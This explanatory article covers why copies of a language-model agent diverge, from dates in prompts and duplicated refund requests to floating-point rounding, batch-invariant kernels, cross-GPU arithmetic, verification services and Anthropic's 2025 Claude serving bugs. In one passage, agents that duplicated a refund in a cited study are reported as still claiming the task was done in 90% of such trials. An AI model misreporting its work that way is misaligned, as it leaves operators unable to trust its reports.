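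If the run on one GPU ended before midnight and the run on another began after it, their prompts contained different dates even though the settings looked identical. The resulting disagreement looked like a hardware effect. Runs with different seeds on a single GPU also disagreed, which looked like random variation, although greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. In tests that spanned two calendar days, the date alone made GPUs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. It affected both the standard software and Cooper and colleagues' remedy, so it could have made a working remedy look like a failure. They held the date constant in all the experiments they reported. Their other two models didn't have this problem because their templates contained no date. Anyone who compares copies can rule out this mistake by first checking that the final prompts match token for token.

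On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, yuchenlin also reported, in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, that an update to the Llama 3.1 template had begun adding the cutoff date and today's date to every system prompt. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, another discussion there, a user found that the template always gave the date as 26 July 2024, although it was already November. Another participant replied that users can set the date explicitly. The wrong date doesn't harm agreement between copies, because it never changes, but updating it at midnight to keep it correct would break premise 2.

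The source code of an inference engine, vLLM's *harmony utils*, inserts the server's current date into the system message of OpenAI's open-weight models if the caller supplies none. In a comment beside the line, a programmer warns, "This brings non-determinism in vLLM. Be careful." Callers can avoid this by supplying a date. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the company's interface added a date that conflicted with the one in the test prompts. Some models handled the conflict better than others, which made the comparison between them unreliable. The developer asked for a way to remove or override the date. Without one, a customer's log of everything it sent to a hosted model can still lack part of the command.

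### When every replica acts

If all three premises hold for five replicas of the refund agent, each outputs the same request to refund $40 after slot 3. If each then sends its request to the bank, the customer receives $200.

Replies to a client don't cause this problem. If replicas fail only by crashing, the client can take the first reply and ignore the rest. Schneider points out that a service receiving requests from a replicated client needs a similar rule. It must recognize the five requests as one and carry out the command once, either on the first request or, if up to f senders may be Byzantine, after f + 1 matching requests. A shop can build this rule into its own systems, but its bank has little reason to do so.

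The Internet Computer is a blockchain platform that runs each program on a group of replicas, typically 13. When a program contacts an ordinary web server, every replica sends the request by default, so a request such as "create order" may reach the server 13 times, according to Internet Computer's *HTTPS outcalls*. The server's responses can differ in timestamps or headers, so each replica removes the variable parts, and at least two thirds of the replicas must then have the same result.

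Even an action that is harmless to repeat can do damage if a repeat arrives late. Suppose each replica sends a request to change a delivery address to Oak Street, then another to change it to Elm Street. If one replica's first request is slow, it may arrive after the address has changed to Elm Street and set it back to Oak Street. For this reason, the Internet Computer doesn't allow certain types of modifying request in its default mode.

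A program on the platform can have a single replica send the request, but it must then trust that replica. It can also check afterward what the server did, or attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognize repeats. Checking is the weakest of these options. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows why with an agent whose refund request has timed out. The agent checks and finds no payment, whether the request was lost or is still on its way. It sends the request again, as it must if the first one was lost, but if the first was only slow, the customer gets two refunds. Waiting longer before checking helps only when the agent knows the maximum delay. With a key, the agent can repeat the same request until it gets an answer, and the server will carry it out exactly once.

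Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 trials with simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials. They duplicated it in 56% of trials when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. Offering a key for every such action cut the overall duplication rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

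These were single agents, but a replicated agent with one sender can face the same problem. If the sender crashes after contacting the bank and before logging the result, the log won't show its successor whether the refund went through. The successor can safely try again only with the first sender's key. A random key generated on each replica would be a hidden input, and the bank would treat the second request as new. A key built from the log, such as "slot 3, refund 1", is the same on every replica. It also limits the damage if the copies have diverged. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. If one copy asks for a $40 refund and another for $30 under the same key, the customer gets only the refund whose request arrives first.

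## Rounding, batch size and copies on identical machines

Suppose the shop now logs everything its agent reads, including the date. It runs two copies with the same weights and software on the same type of GPU. Both use greedy decoding, so neither draws a random number. Premises 1 and 2 hold, but premise 3 often fails on an ordinary server. It requires equal texts to give equal logits, and the logits depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

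### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, rounds after every addition, and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens with the next two fours, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, 4 + 4 gives 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

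```
((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4   gives 1000
(1000 + 4) + (4 + 4)   gives 1010
```

The exact sum is 1,012, so both results are approximations and neither indicates a malfunction. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines (September 2025), gives a more extreme example in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

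Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to fewer than three decimal digits. GPUs usually add long sums in a more precise format and round at the end, which makes mismatches rarer but doesn't prevent them.

### How the batch sets the order

A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The GPU has many cores (114 on one version of Nvidia's H100), and a kernel is fast only if it keeps most of them busy, so the kernel divides its work differently depending on how much there is.

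*CoRun* illustrates this with a GPU that has two cores and a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers. If the batch contains one row, the kernel splits it between the cores. One core adds the first two numbers, the other adds the last two, and the kernel combines the results. If the batch contains four rows, the kernel can keep both cores busy without splitting any, so each core adds whole rows from left to right. On the three-digit machine, the row 1,000, 4, 4, 4 would therefore add up to 1,010 in a batch of one and 1,000 in a batch of four.

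The other customers' requests change only how the GPU divides the work, and their text never enters the row's sum. A busy server admits and finishes requests between one token and the next, so the division can change many times during one answer, and the customer can't tell when.

Thinking Machines found that the kernels a language model normally uses to produce text give the same result each time they run on the same inputs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. A server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches returns the same outputs. Some other kernels do vary between runs, because thousands of threads finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. This is a common explanation for differences in a model's outputs, but it does not apply to the kernels normally used to produce text.

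The batch is therefore a hidden input, and the log could record it like any other. A leader could decide which requests run together, and every replica could run the same batches. But every replica would then have to process every request, so a load balancer could no longer send each request to whichever copy is free. Engineers have mostly tried to make the result independent of the batch instead.

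Repeatability needs testing even when the batch is fixed. *BlockLock* reports repeated runs of one prompt, processed alone on an H100. In one set-up, four runs produced two different texts. The variation appeared with the default attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library. At token 280, one logit was 24.5 instead of 24.625. These are neighboring values in bfloat16, but the change reversed the order of the top two tokens. When that kernel and a reduced-precision multiplication format were both switched off, all repeats were bitwise identical. The tests did not identify which operation inside the kernel was responsible.

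### How often identical copies disagree

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

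These counts put a limit on how often two runs match. Pick two of the 1,000 at random. Whatever text the first one produced, at most 77 of the other 999 runs produced it too. If nᵢ is the number of runs that gave text i, the probability of a match is

P = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (1000 × 999) ≤ 77/999 ≈ 0.077

Two runs match at most about 8% of the time. The rate could be as low as 1.6% if the other 922 runs were spread evenly over the other 79 texts. The probability that five replicas all give the same text is at most about 1 in 30,000.

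This was a long answer to an open question, and short answers match much more often. In the same experiment, 98.4% of pairs still matched after 103 tokens. The first difference was not a factual disagreement, since Queens is in New York City.

*BlockLock* measured the effect more broadly, on five models and three types of GPU, comparing only runs on the same type. The tests kept the batch size fixed and changed only the other prompts in the batch. With 500-token answers, ordinary batching gave identical texts in 52.59% of pairs. That average includes tests in which the request ran alone, so there were no other prompts to change. When one small model was split across two GPUs, agreement fell from 100% for a single request to 72%, 44% and 22% in batches of two, four and eight.

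A separate test of 188 requests that called for a tool is more relevant to the shop. Changing the batch changed the function call in two of them, or about 1%. Texts differ far more often than that, but a shop that handles thousands of refunds a day would still see changed calls regularly.

Image generators have the same problem. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six text-to-image models the same prompt and seed and compared the image made alone with the image made in a batch. Exact replays matched bit for bit, but batching usually changed the image. It changed all 100 of Emu3.5's test images, often in their overall structure, and all of SDXL's, but only slightly. The exception was HiDream-O1, whose images stayed identical in two number formats but changed in a third, so results in one format may not hold in another. Most of the altered images were as good as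 the originals, though some with digits or counters were visibly worse.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on the size or contents of its batch. Most operations in a model handle each number separately, so they need no change. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that add up many numbers.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires adding the squares of those numbers. The batch-invariant version assigns each list to a single core at every batch size. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but the operation is short.

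Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum of products. Standard libraries choose how to split these sums based on the size of the matrices, and may switch to a different hardware instruction. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every size.

Attention is the hardest of the three to make batch-invariant. To produce a token, the model computes weighted sums over all the earlier tokens. In a long conversation this would take one core too long, so kernels split the tokens into pieces and spread them across cores. Ordinary kernels vary the number of pieces with the load. They might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 on a lightly loaded GPU and into fewer, longer pieces on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

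The KV cache can also change the order in which an attention kernel adds numbers. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. The same 128 tokens would fill exactly four blocks if they arrived together. Writing the new entries into the cache first and then processing all 128 as one sequence keeps the order the same.

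With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

AI companies have their own reason to want this property. In reinforcement learning, an inference engine generates answers and a separate training program recomputes the probabilities of their tokens. If the two round differently, the training program is training a slightly different model from the one that answered. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs compute bitwise identical probabilities prevented this, but so did a standard statistical correction.

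DeepSeek (2026) built batch-invariant kernels for training and serving DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. It wrote two kernels for attention. One gives each sequence to a single core, which is efficient when the GPU is full. The other spreads a sequence over several cores when some would otherwise sit idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the results are batch-invariant even though the kernels divide the work differently.

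One kernel that isn't batch-invariant is enough to break batch invariance for the whole model, and AI agents now write kernels. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, found that 19 of 83 released kernels written by agents were not batch-invariant. When they required the agents' kernels to pass a code analysis and a bitwise test before measuring speed, the batch-invariant share rose from 67.6% to 91.9%.

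### Keeping the fast kernels and fixing the shape

Most ordinary kernels have a weaker property, which *CoRun* calls position invariance. As long as the batch size stays the same, a request gets the same result at any position in the batch. A server can therefore keep its fast kernels if it controls the shape of the batches they receive.

*LLM-42* does this only when it checks its work:

1. The server generates a run of tokens, 32 for example, in ordinary batches of any size.
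2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a batch of fixed shape. Since it already has the tokens, it can process all of them at once, which is much faster than generating them.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and throws away the rest.
4. It overwrites the KV cache for the accepted tokens with the values from the check, because matching tokens can still have slightly different cached values behind them.

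The customer sees only checked tokens. Two copies may guess differently in step 1, but they produce the same text because the check has the same shape on both. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

Short runs make checking inefficient, but long runs waste more work after a mismatch. On a small Llama model, the server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens when runs were 32 tokens long and 46.4% when they were 256 tokens long. The system therefore checks short runs from several requests together.

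*CoRun* fixes the shape in advance, so it needs no check afterward. It processes each prompt alone, then generates in a batch that always has 256 places, filling empty ones with dummy tokens.

*BlockLock* reads prompts in batches rather than one at a time. Its main version sorts prompts into classes by length, pads each prompt to the width of its class, and fixes the number of prompts in a batch. For example, in a class 192 tokens wide with four prompts to a batch, a 150-token prompt always occupies one row of a 4 × 192 grid, whatever the lengths of the other three. The guarantee covers only that grid, so a copy that uses batches of four may still disagree with one that uses batches of eight.

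### Testing the deterministic modes

vLLM offers a batch-invariant mode, and another widely used inference engine, SGLang, offers a deterministic one. Qin and colleagues tested both against their bitwise definition of determinism, which must hold whatever other requests the server is handling and whatever its cache contains. The definition doesn't require a request ever to finish.

They varied four things:

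- **Batch:** the other requests, and their number
- **Pieces:** whether the server read a prompt in one go or in pieces
- **Read back:** whether the server had generated a text itself or was reading it afresh
- **Cache:** whether part of the prompt was already in the cache

Each engine ran with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU language Triton. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched in only three of 384 comparisons between generated text and the same text read back. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category of comparison, including batch. The table shows how many comparisons matched on Gemma.

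| Engine and mode | Batch (of 296) | Pieces (of 90) | Read back (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

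These comparisons cover every bit of the logits, so a mismatch need not change a token, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. But the "read back" column matters a lot for replication, because a crashed replica rebuilds its KV cache from the log by reading text that the surviving replicas generated token by token. If reading and generating give different bits, the recovered replica will differ in state from the others, even with an identical log.

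Some of the mismatches on Gemma arise because several of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Whether FA3 masks older tokens depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and masking also changes how FA3 divides its sums. A long conversation can therefore change the rounding in another customer's short conversation in the same batch.

Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, chooses its kernels at startup and doesn't change them with the load. It reuses a cached passage only if the tokens match exactly. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models.

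It also comes with a machine-checked proof in two parts. The part for the engine shows by induction that after every step, each entry in the KV cache has exactly the bits that a fresh computation would give. The part for the kernels shows that a request in a batch goes through the same operations in the same order as it would alone. The engine is about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof is about 65,000.

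The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, that the two parts fit together as intended, and that no infinite or undefined values occur in the attention computation, which Vosti doesn't check for at run time. It covers only a single GPU and excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Some of these models limit how many tokens a sub-network accepts, so other customers' tokens in the batch can keep one from being accepted, and the batch then affects more than rounding. For mixture-of-experts models, which include DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3-235B, the evidence of determinism comes from design and testing.

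### The price of premise 3

The measured costs vary widely, partly because the tests used different models, hardware and loads.

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers (55 before improving attention) |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 24–36% less throughput on large offline jobs |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% less throughput |
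| *LLM-42* | About 2% less throughput when one request in 11 needs determinism |
| *CoRun* | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| *BlockLock* | 5–7% more time than ordinary vLLM, in batches of four |
| Vosti | Generates 1.4–3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode |

Vosti remains slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and than both engines' ordinary modes, and it reads prompts more slowly than either engine.

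The best method depends on how many requests need determinism. With batch-invariant kernels, a single request that needs it slows down every other request in its batch. In a test by *LLM-42*, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of them needed determinism, SGLang fell to 415, while LLM-42 managed 911. But when every request needs determinism, LLM-42 has much more to check. *CoRun* found that LLM-42 was then even slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It also had to reject 45% of the tokens it generated on a mixture-of-experts model, against 24% on an ordinary model of similar size. A shop that wants determinism only for refund decisions could use LLM-42 with little slowdown, but a company that wants all its copies to match would do better with another method.

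Speed also depends on the workload. *CoRun* is efficient when most of its 256 places hold real requests. With only one active request, it is slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode if the batch has more than 64 places. *BlockLock* slows down when prompts in a class differ greatly in length, and it took 43% longer than ordinary batching on one sample of code-editing requests.

Better engineering can reduce some of the overhead. DeepSeek calls the overhead of its batch-invariant attention negligible and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. It gives no figure for the overhead across the whole system, and few operators have the resources to write their own kernels for each new model and GPU.

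Premise 3 can therefore hold for a deployed model, with overhead that a careful operator can often keep low. It holds only while the weights, number format, kernels, compiler, GPU type and number of GPUs per copy stay the same, and with *BlockLock* the batch shape must too. These settings are part of the starting state that premise 1 requires the copies to share. If an operator upgrades the inference engine on only one of two copies, they can give different answers from then on, even with identical weights and logs.

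## Copies on different hardware

Two copies of the shop's refund agent can disagree if one runs on an Nvidia A100 and the other on an H100, a later GPU. This can happen even if both have the same weights and log and use batch-invariant kernels, which make each copy answer a given request the same way however busy it is. *BlockLock* gives its guarantee separately for each type of GPU, and it counts two A6000s sharing a model as a different deployment from a single A6000.

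Running the copies on the same hardware and software is usually enough to restore agreement, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some models with integer weights still varied between runs.

### Why two types of GPU add differently

Software libraries contain many kernels for multiplying matrices and pick one to suit the chip. One common rule splits each long sum into enough pieces to keep the GPU's cores busy. The A100, L40S and H100 that Cooper and colleagues tested have 108, 142 and 114 cores. For the same matrix multiplication in a language model, the rule split each sum into 2 pieces on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, so each GPU added the numbers in a different order.

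Other software uses autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Running the same search on the three GPUs selected the same version for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating it on the A100 changed the selection for one shape because two versions were almost equally fast. Two identical A100s could therefore end up with different kernels if each is autotuned separately.

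Even the same kernel can round differently on two GPUs. Most of the multiplication happens in tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) points out that Nvidia describes their order of addition and rounding as "unspecified" in its documentation.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used experiments to work out the rules a tensor core follows when it adds and rounds numbers. To find the order of addition, they gave it some large numbers that cancel out and some tiny ones. If the hardware adds the large numbers to each other first, they cancel and the tiny ones survive, but rounding wipes out any tiny number added to a large one before then. They tried every possible group of large numbers to find which numbers the hardware combines first. Further tests showed how many digits it keeps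 and which way it rounds. A simulator built from these rules, running on an ordinary processor, matched large GPU multiplications bit for bit.

Tensor cores are deterministic, but their arithmetic rules can change from one generation to the next. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) compares nine GPUs released between 2017 and 2024. With eight-bit numbers, for example, the H100 behaves like GPUs from the L40S's generation, except that it combines twice as many products in one step.

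### Splitting a model over several chips

Large models often need several GPUs, and the number of GPUs can change the answer too. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. Under tensor parallelism, the usual method within one server, every GPU holds a slice of each layer's weights. This method splits some matrices so that each GPU computes different entries of the result in full, and no sum is divided between GPUs. It splits others so that each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs must then add their partial results.

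With the three-digit arithmetic from the discussion of rounding, one GPU that adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1,000, while two GPUs that add two numbers each and then combine their sums get 1,010. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because they fix the order of addition only within each GPU.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs and got different outputs in each case. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, varied by more than 4%. To prevent this, they add the numbers in a fixed tree of pairs. In the example, the order is always (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4). One GPU can compute the whole tree, or two can compute half each and then combine the halves, and the rounded result is 1,010 either way. This makes results bitwise identical for different numbers of GPUs, but the tests did not mix GPU types.

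Operators can avoid this problem by splitting the model so that each GPU holds a set of whole layers, which leaves the sums unchanged.

### Twelve configurations of one model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the combined effect of these differences. They ran four models under greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which varied the type of GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32, which keep 8, 11 and 24 significant binary digits respectively.

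The table shows the standard deviation across the configurations on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems. The reasoning model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the other model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering.

| Number format | Reasoning model: accuracy | Reasoning model: length | Other model: accuracy | Other model: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
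| bfloat16 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens | 0 | 48 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores means that the highest and lowest are at least 17 points apart. A developer who tested the reasoning model on one configuration could therefore have got a very misleading score for another. But the test is so small that a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, even though its text differed between configurations on 99.6% of the problems.

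At one point where two texts split, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

### More digits

Running everything in FP32 makes such splits much rarer, but it doubles memory use and makes the model at least twice as slow. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the model produced different texts across configurations on fewer than 3.4% of the 500 problems.

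LayerCast reduces rounding errors but still lets the order of addition vary. On a machine that keeps four digits instead of three, both orders in the earlier example give the exact sum, 1,012. Other sums need more than four digits, and their last digit can still depend on the order. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and none gave the same bits on all three. The texts usually agreed because the differences were too small to change which token ranked first.

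Agreement of this kind is statistical. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk of changing is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding differences, so ten times more precision makes changed tokens about ten times rarer but does not rule them out. Even in full FP32, one reasoning model in Yuan and colleagues' tests produced different texts on 30% of the hardest programming problems.

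A system may also compute less precisely than its settings indicate. On recent Nvidia GPUs, software often runs "FP32" multiplications on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which rounds the inputs to about as many digits as FP16. The framework PyTorch has a switch to prevent this, but it doesn't affect kernels written in the language Triton. Cooper and colleagues set this switch but specified no precision in their Triton kernels, and the results matched TF32 exactly in all nine test cases.

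### A fixed order on every GPU

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, replaces the kernels for a model's linear layers, the multiplications by its weights that make up most of the computation. It follows four rules:

1. **Use only standard arithmetic.** The kernels avoid tensor cores and use the GPU's ordinary cores, which follow a published standard that specifies every bit of each result.
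2. **Don't tune on the local machine.** The shape of the matrices alone determines the kernel's configuration.
3. **Split sums in a fixed way.** The number of pieces depends only on the length of the sum, and the kernel adds the partial results in a fixed order.
4. **Ignore the rest of the batch.** A request gets the same sequence of additions in any batch of up to 64 during text generation.

Cooper and colleagues switched off each rule in turn to test its effect. With TF32 tensor cores, none of nine multiplications matched on all three GPUs. The A100 and L40S agreed with each other on all nine because they use the same tensor-core instruction, while the H100 uses a different one. When threads added partial results in the order they finished, 50 runs on a single GPU usually gave 50 different results.

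With all four rules, the seven test multiplications that had differed under LayerCast gave bitwise identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four sets of problems. With ordinary bfloat16, 31% to 100% of the problems in a set produced different texts on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. ReproFuse produced identical texts in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and differed on one problem in the twelfth.

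They traced that difference to the attention kernel in the model's first layer on the H100. ReproFuse does not replace attention, normalization, positional encoding, or the sampler. The difference is clearer in the logits than in the texts. The A100 and L40S had bitwise identical gaps between their top two logits at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. ReproFuse therefore gives near-perfect token agreement across the three GPUs, but not the bitwise agreement that classical replication needs.

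ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it is probably still much slower than ordinary serving. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test with a 14-billion-parameter model, in which FP32 with LayerCast took about 12 times as long per token as bfloat16 on an A100 and 13 times as long on an H100. The two tests used different workloads, so their figures can't simply be combined.

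### Exact integers

Integers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding as long as the total fits in the available space. A machine can then add them in any order and get the same result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program, tritify, that runs a whole model this way. It converts the weights to integers once, replaces functions such as the exponential with lookup tables, and uses one fixed rule to scale numbers down.

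Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, produced identical logits on an Apple processor and an AMD server processor, which use different instruction sets. The evidence for GPUs is weaker because Karim compared a GPU with a CPU only on a single matrix multiplication. A larger test split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, across three machines, none of which had enough memory to hold it. On a question about the capital of France, the three machines produced the same seven-token answer as a single machine that read the weights from disk as needed, and the internal results matched after each of the 46 layers. The run took more than ten minutes.

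The integer version is an approximation of the original model. On a 512-token test, its top-ranked token matched the floating-point version's at 509 positions. Its output also depends on the batch, because tritify sets the scale for a group of numbers from the largest one, which may come from another request. For the same reason, reading a text all at once can give different bits from generating it token by token, which is a problem for a replica recovering from the log. Karim reports that another project, Barry's DetLLM, avoids this dependence and gives matching results across two generations of Nvidia GPU and several CPUs, though only for one small model. Karim's company sells services built on tritify.

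### Matching answers instead of bits

Zhu and colleagues argue that many uses don't need identical bits. They found that most of the error comes from rounding each result to 16 bits before the next kernel reads it. Adding numbers in a different order can change a result slightly, which can change the 16-bit value it rounds to, and later layers amplify the change.

Their system, HEAL, keeps more digits at these points while still using fast 16-bit hardware. It splits the input h of a multiplication into a main part and a remainder, each of which fits into 16 bits:

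h × W ≈ h_main × W + (h_rest / 2¹⁰) × W

The tensor cores carry out both multiplications, and HEAL adds the results. It also stores the KV cache as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which usually preserves more precision than 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X. They compared the final answers with reference answers from an H100 running in FP32. With bfloat16, between 8.0% and 16.5% of answers differed from the reference, depending on the model. With HEAL, 0.06% to 0.10% differed. Two copies can disagree only if at least one of them differs from the reference, so at these rates two copies using HEAL would disagree on at most about 0.2% of questions.

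This is action agreement, since only the final answer has to match. In a smaller medical test, many of the answers that still changed at high precision were to questions on which the model had gone back and forth between options. A shop might accept such changes in difficult refund cases, particularly if a person reviews them anyway. HEAL increased the time per token by 70–120%, far less than FP32 did, and it is the only one of these methods tested on GPUs from two manufacturers.

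### Rerunning a request and voting on the bytes

Another option is to use only one type of hardware. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a service that comes closer than any of these systems to a replicated state machine for language models. They work for Eigen Labs, which sells the service, and they ran the tests themselves.

A request to EigenAI specifies the software container, the GPU type, the driver version, the decoding method, the seed and the prompt. The container also fixes the inference software, so these fields cover much of what premises 1 and 2 require. A single operator runs the request and publishes the encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt. Others then have a limited time to challenge the result:

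1. The system selects a committee of verifiers, who have deposited money that they can lose for misconduct.
2. Each verifier decrypts the request inside protected hardware and runs it again in the specified environment.
3. Each verifier votes on whether its output matches the published answer byte for byte.
4. If at least two thirds find a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses money from its deposit, and the committee's majority output replaces the answer.

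The two-thirds threshold, like the large quorums in Byzantine protocols, protects against verifiers that report false results. Unlike ordinary replicas, the verifiers run a request only when someone challenges it, so most requests take about as much computation as they would on one machine. However, a wrong answer stands if nobody challenges it in time.

Voting on bytes works only if honest machines agree exactly, because otherwise a rounding difference would look like fraud. Alves and colleagues made 10,000 runs on two H100 servers, and all the logits and tokens matched. The outputs still matched when the team varied the batch size by 20% and ran other work alongside on the GPUs. None of the outputs matched bit for bit between an A100 and an H100, so every verifier for a request must use the same type of GPU. Deterministic execution added about 1.8% to the response time.

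Early in testing, even matching machines sometimes produced different outputs because of faulty memory. Turning on error correction, which repairs flipped bits, solved the problem. EigenAI doesn't yet record calls to outside tools, so the results of those calls remain hidden inputs.

### Claude on three hardware platforms

A company that serves millions of people may need to run a model on more than one type of chip. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three separate faults affected Claude's answers.

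The first was the routing error that sent short requests to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 made it much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. On other companies' platforms, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Google's on September 16, when the rollout on Amazon's was still under way.

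On August 25, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its TPU servers. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

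The third fault was a bug in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs. Its history went back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some later operations to FP32. Different parts of the program could therefore rank different tokens highest, which could cause the top token to be dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

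In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that it believed had fixed the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared could also depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

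Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It rolled back the change for Opus 3 on September 12 after users reported similar problems. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. It then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and moved more of the calculation to FP32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

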